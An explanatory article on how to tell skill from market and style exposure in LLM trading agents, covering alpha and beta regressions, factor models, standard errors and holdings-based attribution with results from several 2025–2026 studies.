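# Telling skill from market exposure in AI trading agents

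## What an AI trading agent's return is made of

An AI trading agent is a program that repeatedly asks a large language model what to buy or sell, then carries out the answer. These agents trade stocks, cryptocurrencies, currencies and contracts on future events. Their makers and users mostly judge them by return, meaning how much the account gained or lost. A good return may come from good decisions, but it may also come from holding assets while their whole market rose, from luck, or from a test that gave the model information about how the period ended. Investors have long faced the same problem in judging human fund managers, and the methods finance developed for it carry over fairly well to AI agents.

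In work on trading agents, "the agent beat the benchmark" can mean two things, because finance and AI research use the word "benchmark" differently. In finance, a benchmark is the simple holding that a fund tries to beat, such as an index fund, which owns the stocks in a market index. In AI research, it is a test used to score systems. From here on, "benchmark" means a test of AI systems, and "reference portfolio" means the simple holding. For US stocks, the usual reference portfolio is SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large companies.

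### One decision cycle

Every AI trading agent runs in a loop. A program around the model, called the harness, collects prices, the state of the account, and sometimes news, and writes them into a prompt. The model replies with orders. The harness sends these to a broker or a simulator, which fills them (completes the trades at some price) and charges for doing so. The harness then waits and starts again.

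*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) had six models trade 56 large US stocks, with one decision after every fifth market close. The prompt describes the market's trend, lists the account's cash and positions, and gives each stock's recent returns, its distance from its own averages and up to three headlines. The model answers in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and an empty list means "hold everything". Orders fill at the next morning's opening price. Each fill costs 0.05% plus a tenth of the overnight price gap, and large orders cost more. If the harness cannot read a reply, the agent keeps its current positions, which happened at 4 of 4,394 steps.

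Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* documents a trade in which the same loop runs faster and with real money. In October 2025 the start-up gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest named Alpha Arena, and its harness called each model every two to three minutes. On the morning of 19 October, Claude's prompt contained recent bitcoin prices, some indicators computed from them, and an account worth $10,259. Claude replied with an order to buy 0.62 bitcoin with 20-fold leverage, which means putting down only a twentieth of the position's price. It set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop-loss (a price at which to sell to limit the loss) of $106,361, and stated a confidence of 0.72. The prompt had shown a price of $107,982.50, and the order filled at $108,026. Claude kept the position through 443 consecutive evaluations over the next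 15 hours and 44 minutes, until the price crossed the target and the position closed automatically.

Bitcoin had risen by about 2.8%. The position of 0.62 bitcoin was worth some $67,000, six and a half times what the account held, so it earned roughly $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. The same order placed at random would have made the same money. Claude's reply gave reasons that read like analysis (strong momentum, room to rise), but one winning trade cannot show whether they had anything to do with the win.

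### Backtests, simulated money and real money

A backtest replays past market data and lets the agent trade it. It costs little, and an evaluator can repeat it over the same days for every new model. Its particular weakness with language models is that they may remember the period being replayed. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that when a 2026 model trades through a replay of March 2020, its training data already covers the crash. Evaluators can restrict the replay to the months after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, but that leaves only a short stretch of one market.

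A live test uses market data as it arrives, so future data cannot leak into it. But a live test cannot be repeated on the same days. Wang points out that a model released next year can never trade live on the days used for today's ranking, and that two agents are comparable only if they ran at the same time.

Many live tests use simulated money (paper trading), where a program pretends to fill orders at current prices. This tends to make an agent's results look better than they would with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 500 user-created agents that traded crypto contracts from June to August 2026, mostly in simulated accounts of $10,000. The agents lost money even though the simulator filled every order with no slippage, the gap between the price a trader sees and the price the trader gets, and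 closed failing leveraged positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have. The simulator also left out the regular funding payments that real holders of these contracts make to or receive from each other.

Nof1 chose real money for Alpha Arena because it believed paper trading cannot reproduce execution difficulties or counterparties who profit from an agent's mistakes. Trading with real money captures actual trading costs, but it doesn't show where a gain came from, and it tends to keep tests short and small. ThinkAdvisor suggests the contests may end quickly because most of the agents lose.

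### The basic measures

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Change in the account's value over a period, after costs | $10,000 becomes $10,800: 8% |
| Basis point (bp) | One hundredth of a percent | A cost of 5 bp on a $10,000 order is $5 |
| Excess return | Return above that of T-bills, short-term US government debt that investors treat as nearly riskless | 8% while T-bills pay 4%: 4% |
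| Volatility | Standard deviation of returns, usually scaled to a year | A daily figure of 1% is about 16% a year |
| Drawdown | Fall from a peak to a later low | $12,000 drops to $9,000: 25%, even if the account recovers |
| Sharpe ratio | Average excess return divided by volatility | 4% over 16%: 0.25 |
| Beta (market exposure) | How many percent a portfolio tends to move when its market moves one percent | With a beta of 0.6, a 10% market fall tends to cost 6% |
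| Alpha | Average return left after market and style exposures have been accounted for | Excess return of 8%, of which exposures explain 6%: alpha is 2% |

Usage varies a little between authors. Wang, for one, also writes "excess return" for the amount by which a stock beat SPY, whereas here it always means the return over T-bills. Beta and alpha are estimates, which analysts obtain from a regression on daily returns. With market exposure alone, the relation between them is

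excess return of the portfolio = alpha + beta × excess return of the market + a random remainder,

and each style exposure adds a further term of the same form as the market's.

### An agent that decides nothing

Suppose an agent always keeps 60% of its money in an index fund and 40% in cash, whatever the prompt contains. In a year when the market rises 20%, it makes about 12%. It has trailed the market by eight points, and its owner may well look for a better agent. If the market falls 20% the next year, the agent loses about 12% and looks prudent. Both returns come from the fixed allocation, since the agent made no decisions in either year. Interest on the cash would change the returns slightly (to 13.6% and -10.4% with T-bills at 4%) but not the argument.

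Over the two years together, the agent beats the market. If cash earns no interest, $100 in the market grows to $120 and then shrinks to $96, while $100 with the agent grows to $112 and then shrinks to $98.56. Someone could truthfully advertise that the agent beat the market over a full cycle with lower volatility and smaller drawdowns, even though its beta is 0.6 throughout and its alpha is zero. The agent's Sharpe ratio equals the market's, because holding cash reduces the average excess return and the volatility in the same proportion.

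Wang's results look much like this. In runs that hid the companies' names, the six models averaged between -0.6% and 8.1% over a 2026 period in which SPY gained 12.1%. In 2022, when SPY lost 18.6%, the models' averages ranged from -8.4% to +1.4%, all better than the market. On an average day the agents held 57% of their money in stocks in 2026 and 44% in 2022. Holding only part of their money in stocks is enough to explain most of the contrast between the two years, so the 2022 results alone would be misleading evidence that language models are good at protecting capital. The lower share in 2022 could reflect some judgement about when to stay out, but averages alone can't settle that.

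### What a return mixes together

The 60% agent's return came only from its market exposure. Real agents usually also have style exposure, a tilt toward a group of assets that move together, such as growth stocks (companies whose investors expect fast expansion) or recent winners. Most of Wang's agents leaned away from growth stocks in 2026 and gained little by it. The same lean saved them money in 2022 because the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy in technology companies, fell by about a third. Such a tilt can last for years without anyone having chosen it for a good reason, and it can be mistaken for stock picking.

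Market timing means raising exposure before rises and cutting it before falls. An agent that goes from 60% to 20% in stocks the week before a crash loses less than one that stays at 60%. Selection is the part of the return that comes from which assets the agent held, given its exposures. Two agents may both keep 60% in stocks, with the same tilts, and still earn different returns over the year because they owned different companies. People who credit an agent with skill usually mean timing or selection.

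Trading costs reduce an agent's return, and they grow with every trade. In the earlier of the two systems that Barton and colleagues studied, each crypto token swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought and later sold had to gain more than 4.5% to break even. The fee in the simulated accounts was far lower, 5.5 basis points per side on a common scale, but it still made up $69,000 of a combined loss of $217,000. Küçükoğlu (2026) concludes more generally in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?* that a statistically detectable pattern may still be too weak to cover the cost of trading on it.

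Chance and look-ahead also belong on the list, but they distort the other parts of the return instead of adding one. A year of trading is one draw from many possible years, and a language model samples its answers, so the same agent may trade the same days differently on a second run. Either source of chance can make selection or timing look good once. Look-ahead is any route by which information from after a decision reaches that decision. One route is the model's memory of the test period. A simpler one is a backtest that matches news to prices by date. If a headline is published at 16:05, five minutes after the US market closes, the agent trades at the 16:00 price on news that nobody had yet.

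### Markets as a test of intelligence, and agents for everyone

This matters beyond investing because some contest organisers offer trading results as a measure of machine intelligence. Their argument starts from a real weakness of ordinary AI benchmarks. The questions and answers end up in the training data of later models, so a high score may come from memory. Nof1 makes this point and wants AI research to move toward competitive real-world tests. Its founder, Jay Azhang, went further, saying "Markets are the ultimate test of intelligence" (quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws*). Nazari, in *Financial Markets*, a talk for the trading firm Susquehanna, also presented markets as the ultimate testbed for intelligence, because models that fit the past too closely do badly in them. Yu, Li and You (2025) object in the academic paper *LiveTradeBench* that static tests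 lack real dynamics and uncertainty.

No model can have memorised next week's prices, but a contest's score can still reward market exposure rather than skill. In a falling market, an account that holds only cash and uses no model will outrank most of the models. In a rising market, a leveraged bet on the whole market will do the same. Nof1 was more careful than the slogan suggests, and warned that early success might be luck and that a single run should not be used to name a best model. The trading platform BingX advertised its own contest as one in which "intelligence and strategy determine the outcome", and let users copy the models' trades with one click.

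Copying is only one way the public has started to hand money to these systems. The US broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, according to Robinhood (2026), when it announced agents inside its own app that need no technical setup. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, puts the broker's customer base at roughly 29 million and adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents. Robinhood said on its October earnings call that customers held more than $250 million in agent accounts (Chinese transcript in 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). That is around $1,700 per account on September's count, so most people seem to be trying the agents with modest sums.

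Early results elsewhere were poor. Of the 3,505 agents that users funded with real cryptocurrency in Barton and colleagues' earlier system, 16.2% finished the 21 days in profit. Azhang, whose company sells retail traders a system for building such agents, told Bloomberg in a report carried by ThinkAdvisor that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves."

Robinhood limits an agent to the money in the agent's own account and by default asks the customer to approve each trade. Roberts found it unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong. Robinhood's position is that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that acting on the agent's suggestions is like acting on a friend's. On that view, the customer must judge whether an agent's past return helps predict its next one.

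## Separating market exposure from alpha with a regression

In the 1960s people ranked mutual funds by return, much as contest organisers now rank trading agents. A ranking shows which of two funds did better, but both may have done badly for the risk they took. In *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, Jensen (1968) wanted an absolute standard. He asked what a fund with a given market exposure would have earned if its manager could not forecast prices, and compared the fund's actual return with that figure. The method needs only the account's returns and the market's, so an evaluator can apply it to an AI agent without seeing its prompts.

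### The one-factor regression

For a daily record, the regression is

r(t) = α + β × m(t) + e(t)

Here r(t) is the portfolio's return on day t minus that day's T-bill return, and m(t) is the market's return minus the T-bill return. Alpha (α) and beta (β) are single numbers for the whole period, and e(t) is the remainder for day t. A least-squares fit finds the α and β that make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible. Beta is the covariance of r and m divided by the variance of m, and alpha is the average of r minus β times the average of m. On a scatter plot with m on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical, beta is the slope of the fitted line, and alpha is its height where m is zero, meaning the market earned exactly the T-bill rate. Analysts usually multiply a daily alpha by 252 trading days, so 0.01% a day becomes about 2.5% a year.

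Subtracting the T-bill return first matters for agents that hold a lot of cash. The earlier agent that decides nothing always keeps 40% of its money in T-bills. If T-bills return 4%, regressing its raw returns on the market's raw returns would give an alpha of 1.6%, which is only the interest on its cash. Using excess returns for both gives an alpha of zero, as it should.

Jensen took the equation from the capital asset pricing model, in which an asset's expected excess return is proportional to its beta, so the line passes through the origin and alpha is zero. He allowed the intercept to differ from zero. A manager who can pick securities will tend to hold ones with positive remainders, and the average of those gains appears as a positive intercept. Someone who buys stocks at random and keeps them should expect an intercept of zero. The intercept can easily be negative, because research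 and trading cost money whether or not the forecasts are good.

Jensen ran the regression on 115 US funds, using 10 to 20 yearly returns for each. Their average beta was 0.84, so comparing them directly with the index would have been unfair to them in a rising market. Even after this adjustment, the average alpha net of expenses was -1.1% a year, with 76 funds below zero and 39 above. Three funds had a significantly positive alpha, fewer than the five or six expected by luck among 115 funds with no skill. When Jensen added back the funds' expenses (all but brokerage commissions, for which he had no data), the average rose only to -0.4%.

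### Two agents in a year when the market earned 20%

Suppose the market earns 20% above T-bills in a year, while agent A earns 30% above T-bills and agent B earns 12%. A leaderboard ranked by return puts A first. The regression gives A a beta of 1.4 and B a beta of 0.4.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess return | 30% | 12% |
| Beta | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Earned by market exposure | 1.4 × 20% = 28% | 0.4 × 20% = 8% |
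| Alpha | 2% | 4% |

B now ranks above A, although A earned more, 30% against 12%. B's owner can close that gap by borrowing an amount equal to the whole account and putting it in an index fund. The combined position has the same beta as A, 1.4, and earns 12% + 20% = 32%, two points more than A. This assumes that the owner can borrow at the T-bill rate. Most people pay more, and at two points above that rate the advantage is gone. If the market loses 20% the next year and the alphas and betas stay the same, A loses 26% and B, without the borrowing, loses 4%.

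The example treats the alphas as known, but in practice they are estimates, and one year of daily returns is too little data to distinguish an alpha of 2% from one of 4%. The example also assumes that each agent's beta stayed constant. Jensen showed that if a manager raises exposure before the market rises, the estimated beta is too low and the estimated alpha is too high, so gains from successful timing are counted as alpha.

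### Adding style factors

By the early 1990s researchers had found groups of stocks whose average returns market beta could not explain. Small companies were one group, and companies with a low share price relative to their accounting value were another. Fama and French (1993), in *Common risk factors in the returns on stocks and bonds*, added a factor for each. A factor here is the daily return of a portfolio that holds one group of stocks and bets against the opposite group. With both, the regression becomes

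r(t) = α + β × m(t) + s × SMB(t) + h × HML(t) + e(t)

SMB ("small minus big") is the return of small companies' stocks minus that of large companies' stocks. HML ("high minus low") is the return of value stocks, which have a high accounting value relative to their price, minus that of growth stocks. The coefficients s and h are the portfolio's style exposures. If s is 0.3, the portfolio tends to gain an extra 0.3% on a day when small companies beat large ones by 1%. A negative h means the portfolio leans toward growth stocks.

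Mark Carhart's 1997 study of mutual funds made momentum, the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers, a standard fourth factor. Carhart found that funds with a good year tended to have another good one, both in raw returns and in one-factor alpha. Most of this persistence came from momentum, because last year's best funds were holding last year's best stocks. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* reproduced Carhart's pattern for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018, partly because returns to the favoured styles had fallen. So for three decades, style exposure could look like skill in a one-factor regression. Current work often uses six factors, adding one for company profitability and one for how heavily companies invest.

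Adding a factor to the regression can change whether an agent appears to have skill. Suppose agent A also had an exposure of 0.5 to a growth factor that earned 6% that year. If its beta stays at 1.4, the growth exposure accounts for another 3 points of its return, and its alpha drops from 2% to -1%.

A four-factor regression takes five columns of daily numbers as input. It outputs one alpha, four exposures, a standard error for each of these, and R², the share of the portfolio's day-to-day variation that the factors account for.

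### Standard errors when the days are related

The standard error is how far an estimate typically is from the true value. Dividing the estimated alpha by its standard error gives the t-statistic, and by convention an alpha counts as significant when t is above about 2 or below about -2. An agent whose true alpha is zero gets a t-statistic in that range in roughly one test out of twenty.

The textbook formula for the standard error assumes that each day's remainder is unrelated to the next day's and that all days are equally volatile. Trading accounts violate both assumptions. Volatile days come in clusters. If an agent holds a stock that investors re-price slowly over a week, that week's remainders tend to have the same sign, so 250 such days contain less information than 250 unrelated ones. The textbook standard error is then too small and the t-statistic too large.

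The usual repair is the Newey-West correction. For a plain average over T days, the corrected standard error is √S / T, where

S = Σ e(t)² + 2 × Σ (1 − k/(L+1)) × [Σ e(t) × e(t−k)], for k = 1 to L

The first sum runs over single days and is what the simple formula uses. The second adds the products of remainders k days apart, for k up to L (the number of lags). These products are positive on average when remainders on nearby days tend to have the same sign. The weights shrink as k grows (with four lags they are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2), which keeps S from being negative. For an alpha with several factors, the same calculation uses vectors instead of single numbers.

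Suppose the remainders on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.2, and each further day multiplies the correlation by 0.2. With four lags, S grows by about 38% and the standard error by 17%. The alpha stays the same, but a t-statistic of 2.2 falls to 1.9 and is no longer significant.

The number of lags an analyst needs depends on how long the dependence lasts. Four or five are common for ordinary daily returns, but *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) needed 19. The study recorded daily buy and sell calls by three language models on 24 large US-listed stocks and scored each call by the stock's return over the next 20 trading days. Two calls on the same stock on consecutive days therefore share 19 of their 20 days, and treating them as separate evidence would overstate the statistical significance of the results.

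Whether a borderline alpha is statistically significant can depend entirely on how its error is estimated. One of Zhang's policies had an alpha of 4.9% per 20 days against the Nasdaq 100. Its 95% interval excluded zero with Newey-West errors, but ran from -0.8% to 6.1% with a block bootstrap, which redraws whole stretches of 20 dates to see how much the estimate moves.

### The design of rta-bench-1

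Wang's study of trading agents, some of whose returns appeared earlier, is the most thorough application of this regression to language models so far. Its benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the US stock market. The 2026 period, from 2 January to 11 November, covers 217 trading days of a rising market with a sell-off in March. The 2022 period covers 251 days of slow decline. The 2020 period covers 253 days. SPY lost a third of its value in 23 trading days during the Covid crash, then rebounded to finish 17.2% up.

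In each period an agent starts with $100,000 and may buy any of the 56 stocks, which span 11 sectors. It can hold at most ten at a time and cannot borrow or short stocks. Idle cash earns the T-bill return. The agent makes weekly decisions, about 43 to 50 per period. The system prompt describes the task and the reply format but recommends no trading style, so a tilt in the portfolio comes from the model and the market data.

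Wang tested six models from four companies: GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and Llama 3.2 3B from Meta. They range from a very small open-weight model to mid-size commercial ones, so the results do not cover the strongest systems of late 2026. Of the 91 runs, 48 were blind, with code names in place of companies and dates, and 43 used the real names. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini and Llama ran with three seeds each, and the Claude models with one. Wang also repeated some runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini on a fixed version of the code.

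For every run, Wang regressed the daily excess return on four factors:

- the market, which is SPY minus T-bills;
- size, which is small companies minus SPY;
- growth, which is the Nasdaq 100 minus SPY (so a positive exposure means a lean toward growth, the reverse of HML);
- momentum, which is the best third of the 56 stocks minus the worst third, ranked by their return from six months to one month before.

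The standard errors use Newey-West with four lags.

### What the regression found

None of the 91 alphas was significant. The largest t-statistic in absolute value was 1.79, for a 2020 run of GPT-5.6 Luna with an alpha of -20.2% a year. Averaged over all runs, alpha was -2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from -4.7% to 0.1%. Wang computed that interval by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period, because several runs of one model over the same days are not independent evidence. The average is more precise than the alpha of any single run, which typically has a standard error of about 7.2% a year.

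The table shows averages for the blind runs in the two most different periods. Returns are in percent, and alphas are in percent per year.

| Model | 2026 return | 2026 beta | 2026 alpha | 2022 return | 2022 beta | 2022 alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | 0.35 | +3.5 | -3.7 | 0.29 | -3.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | 0.70 | -1.6 | -8.4 | 0.46 | -8.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | 0.59 | -1.2 | -5.3 | 0.58 | -1.0 |
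| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | 0.59 | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.55 | -0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | 0.23 | -3.2 | +1.4 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.6 | 0.19 | -8.7 | -1.6 | 0.25 | +2.7 |
| SPY | +12.1 | 1 | 0 | -18.6 | 1 | 0 |

In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. Because the parts of a return can have opposite signs, Wang calculates this share from their sizes, ignoring the signs. If an agent gains 6 points from the market, loses 2 from its lean toward small companies and loses 1 in alpha, the sizes add up to 9 points, and the exposures account for 8 of them. The median R² was 0.66, so about a third of the daily variation came from something other than the four factors. The agents' own bets on individual stocks moved the account from day to day but did not add to it on average.

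Market betas ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across all 91 runs, and the low betas are most of the reason all six models lost less than SPY in 2022. Haiku 5.5 did best that year, with a beta of 0.01 and only four trading decisions in the whole period. Its 1.4% gain is roughly what a savings account would have paid. In 2026, the same caution left it almost ten percentage points behind the market.

Sonnet 4.6 had a beta of 0.55 in a market that fell 18.6%, so it should have lost around ten points, yet it finished at +0.4%. Much of the gap probably came from the lean away from growth stocks that most of the agents shared. Sonnet's alpha was -0.5% after the style factors, but an analyst who left them out would have credited it with a large gain from picking stocks in a bear market. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a four-factor alpha of -8.9%, because it lost 8.4% when its exposures should have left it near zero.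 That loss looks neutral if it is compared only with a half-invested index fund, which would have lost about as much.

Some single runs did very well. One of GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs in 2026 returned 16.1%, beating SPY with a beta of only 0.35. Its alpha was 11.1% a year, with a t-statistic of 1.7. The same model's other five runs over the same days had alphas between -4.0% and 4.8%. The highest alpha in the whole study, 23.8% a year, came from a 2020 run of Llama that made five trading decisions. In a contest that ran each model once, either of these runs could easily have put its model first.

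### The choice of reference portfolio

All the comparisons above use SPY, which is a less neutral benchmark than it looks. The next table shows total returns, in percent, for SPY and other simple portfolios.

| Portfolio | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY | +12.1 | -18.6 | +17.2 |
| All 56 stocks in equal weights | +11.4 | -12.4 | +40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | -5.9 | +67.4 |
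| Best model average (blind runs) | +8.1 | +1.4 | +25.4 |
| Worst model average (blind runs) | -0.6 | -8.4 | +0.9 |

The second row shows a flaw in the stock list. Wang chose the 56 stocks from today's large companies and used the same list for 2020. This creates survivorship bias, because the list leaves out companies that were large in 2020 but have since shrunk, and includes companies that have boomed since. Buying equal amounts of every stock on the list and holding them beat SPY by almost 23 points in 2020 and by 6 points in 2022, but did not beat it in 2026. The advantage shrinks as the test period gets closer to when Wang drew up the list. Some of it may also come from the equal weights, since SPY gives the largest companies far more weight.

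Sonnet 4.6, the only model to beat SPY in 2020, made 25.4% and still trailed the do-nothing portfolio by nearly 15 points. An agent that picked 2020 stocks at random from this list could expect to beat SPY, yet four of the six models averaged a negative alpha that year. Because the bias helped every agent, it makes a finding of no skill more convincing, but it would have undermined any positive alphas for 2020. An evaluator can avoid the bias by using the list of large companies as it stood on the first day of the test, or reduce it by regressing on the equal-weight portfolio instead of SPY.

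The trend-following rule buys and sells when moving averages of a stock's price cross. It makes no forecast, and it beat every agent in 2026 and 2020 because it held rising stocks for months. Wang takes this as a reason to compare every agent with a trend rule. That is sensible, but trend following was the best of the study's five textbook rules in those two years, and picking the winner afterwards introduces hindsight. A rule that bought stocks at new 20-day highs lost 6.5% in 2026, and one that bought after positive headlines lost 16.3% in 2022. Five of the six models also beat the trend rule in 2022. Wang gives only returns for the rules, so readers can't tell how much of the 67.4% was alpha and how much came from the list and from momentum.

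The right reference portfolio depends on the question. If the question is whether to use an agent at all, the comparison is with what the owner would otherwise hold, usually an index fund and some cash. If the question is whether the agent can pick stocks, the fair comparison is with all the stocks it could choose from. In both cases, the reference should be something a person could have bought cheaply on the first day, and the evaluator should name it before seeing any results.

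### Does alpha depend on the factors?

The most serious complaint about the method is that alpha depends on the choice of factors, because alpha is whatever the listed factors fail to explain. *Which Portfolios?* (2026) tested several standard factor models on plain baskets of stocks. On baskets sorted by company characteristics, the six-factor model described above had the smallest errors. On 47 industry baskets, the simplest model, which includes only the market, had the smallest errors. The share of industry baskets with a significant alpha ranged from 4.3% to 34.0% depending on the model. Holding a basket of utilities, for example, takes no skill, so a significant alpha there comes from the model rather than from a manager's skill.

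The results for language models show the same sensitivity. Zhang's policy buys when a rule combining the three models' calls signals a buy, and sells when one of the models, DeepSeek, calls a sell. Its alpha was 4.9% per 20 days against the Nasdaq 100, but -0.7% (interval -4.4% to 3.1%) with six factors on a sample that ended two months earlier. The dollar portfolio implied by its trades had an alpha of 51% a year against the Nasdaq 100 (t-statistic 2.00, interval 1% to 100%). Most of that alpha came from two stocks, Micron and AMD, and Zhang had developed the rules on the same data.

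The two scoring methods also gave different betas, 0.69 call by call and 1.63 for the invested dollars. The lower figure is an artefact of Zhang's call-by-call score, which gives each sell call the stock's return with the sign reversed, so the sells had a beta of -1.56 and cancelled most of the buys' 1.66. But the account's sells only closed positions and were never bets against a stock. To measure an account's exposure, an evaluator should therefore regress the account's own daily return, not the returns scored for its calls.

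One reply to the complaint is that alpha was never meant to be absolute. Fama and French note that uses of their factors "do not require that the true factors have been identified", only that the factors describe average returns well. For someone choosing an agent, it is enough to give no credit for any exposure that a cheap fund can provide, whatever the theory of risk behind it. Wang's market, size and growth factors fit that rule, since an investor can hold all three through ordinary index funds. The momentum factor fits less well, because it requires constant trading and betting against losing stocks. An agent that captures momentum at low cost may deserve more credit than a four-factor regression gives it.

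The complaint also has less force when the verdict survives a change of factors. Wang added three factors built from news (how positive a stock's headlines were, their tone as scored by GPT-5.6 Luna, and how many there were). The median R² stayed at 0.66, and the largest t-statistic moved only from 1.79 to 1.91. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, offer a case on the other side. From April 2025 to January 2026 they had a language model with web search score each of the thousand or so largest US companies every trading day, and followed the 20 it liked best. Over 158 days the average excess return was 0.370% a day. The alpha was 0.301% with the market alone, 0.319% with three factors, 0.336% with five and 0.334% with six, and every one of these was significant. Style exposures evidently don't explain that result. (Chen and Pu's text gives 0.184% a day for the six-factor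 alpha, little more than half the figure in their table. Both versions are significant.)

An alpha that stays stable across factor lists can still be wrong if all the regressions share a fault. Chen and Pu measured their portfolio from one morning's opening to the next, while the published daily factors run from close to close, so the two series cover different hours. Jensen had warned that errors in the market's measured return pull beta toward zero, which pushes alpha up in a rising market. Chen and Pu's market beta was only 0.35 in the six-factor regression. They interpret this as a sign of a defensive portfolio, but it is strangely low for 20 large companies with a strong lean toward growth. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) avoids the mismatch in hours by valuing its portfolios at the close whenever it uses the factors.

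The paper's table allows a rough check. Adding the market factor lowered alpha by 0.069 percentage points a day at a beta of 0.47, so the market must have averaged about 0.15% a day above T-bills. With a beta of 1, alpha would be 0.22% a day instead of 0.30%, so the mismatch could account for about a quarter of the one-factor alpha.

The complaint does establish that the factor list is a choice, and that anyone who chooses the factors after seeing the results can influence the conclusion. Evaluators can limit this by naming the factors in advance, reporting alpha with and without each group, and checking that every column covers the same hours. They can also estimate exposures from the agent's holdings instead of its returns, as *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) does with nine style factors.

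### Leveraged and crypto agents

A regression on SPY makes sense for an agent that trades large US stocks. For an agent that trades bitcoin, SPY explains little of the account's returns, so the regression counts bitcoin's return over the period as alpha. Such an agent needs a crypto market factor, which could be bitcoin itself or, if the agent trades many coins, a basket weighted by market value. Zhang used the Nasdaq 100 for a list of mostly technology stocks for the same reason.

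The same regression works for leveraged trades, since leverage only raises beta. Measured against a bitcoin factor, Claude's winning trade in Alpha Arena had a beta of about 6.5 and an alpha of zero. Measured against SPY, it would have looked like an 18% alpha earned in less than a day.

Leverage makes two of the regression's assumptions less reliable. One is that beta is constant. As that trade gained, the account grew while the number of bitcoins stayed the same, so the exposure fell from 6.5 to about 5.7 times the account without any new decision. After a loss it would have risen. A single beta for a whole contest averages over these changes, so an evaluator who has the position records should compute the exposure for each interval instead.

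The other assumption is that the account borrows at the T-bill rate. Holders of crypto contracts instead pay or receive funding, several times a day on many exchanges. If the account's returns leave out these payments, as they did in the simulated accounts of Barton and colleagues, the estimated alpha is too high when the position owes funding, and the error grows with leverage.

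## Separating style from stock picking with the agent's holdings

A regression on an account's returns infers the account's exposures from how its value moved. An evaluator of an AI agent often doesn't need to infer them, because the harness logs every position. With that log, the evaluator can calculate the agent's exposures each day and what each one earned. This method, called holdings-based attribution, suits an agent whose portfolio changes constantly because each day is calculated separately, but it needs far more data than daily returns.

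KTD-Fin, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built for *From Knowing to Doing*, applies the method to ten language models trading Chinese stocks.

### One regression per day

For each trading day, the evaluator runs a regression across all the stocks the agent could have bought:

r(i) = f + x(i,1) × λ(1) + … + x(i,9) × λ(9) + ε(i)

r(i) is the return of stock i from the previous close to today's, and x(i,k) is the stock's exposure to style k as of the day before. The regression estimates f, the return common to all stocks that day; λ(k), the return from one unit of exposure to style k; and ε(i), the remaining return of stock i.

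This regression has one data point per stock and estimates payoffs from known exposures, whereas the previous section's had one per day and estimated exposures from known factor returns. With a single style, we can plot each stock's return on one day against its exposure. The slope of the fitted line is the style's payoff, and its height at zero exposure is the common return.

KTD-Fin uses nine styles, all computed from prices and trading volumes, including volatility over the last 60 days. To convert volatility into an exposure, the evaluator limits the most extreme values, subtracts the average across stocks and divides by the standard deviation. An exposure of 0 then means average volatility, and +1 means one standard deviation above average. The exposures used for a given day must be computed from earlier data. If a stock jumps 9% today, its momentum exposure tonight will reflect that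 jump, so using tonight's exposure to explain today's return would wrongly attribute part of the jump to style.

The agent's weights then split its return. The common part is the share of the account in stocks times f. The style part is the portfolio's weighted exposure to each style times that style's payoff, summed over the styles. Selection is the weighted sum of the remainders. (The formula in *From Knowing to Doing* gives every agent the whole of f, which is exact only for an account without cash. The published common parts differ between agents, so the actual calculation evidently allowed for cash.)

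### Two stocks, one style

Suppose that one day the regression across 300 stocks gives a common return of 1.0% and a payoff of 0.5% per unit of volatility exposure. An agent has 60% of its account in stock X, 30% in stock Y and 10% in cash.

| | Stock X | Stock Y | Agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility exposure | +2 | -1 | 0.6 × 2 - 0.3 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Return | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.56% |
| Common part | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9 × 1.0% = 0.90% |
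| Style part | 1.0% | -0.5% | 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.45% |
| Selection | 0.5% | -0.3% | 0.6 × 0.5% - 0.3 × 0.3% = 0.21% |

Stock X returned 2.5%, but the expected return that day for a stock that volatile was 2.0%. Choosing these two stocks over similar ones accounted for only 0.21 percentage points of the agent's 1.56% return.

The regression must include many more stocks than the agent holds. If X and Y were the whole market, the line would pass through both points, leaving no remainder, and selection would be zero whatever the agent bought.

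### Older versions of the method

Fund analysts used holdings to explain returns long before AI agents existed. Brinson, Hood and Beebower (1995), in *Determinants of Portfolio Performance*, compared 91 large US pension plans with passive portfolios that held each plan's normal mix of asset classes. Holding more of a class than usual when it does well counts as timing, and owning better securities within the class counts as selection. The plans earned 9.01% a year from 1974 to 1983, against 10.11% for the passive portfolios.

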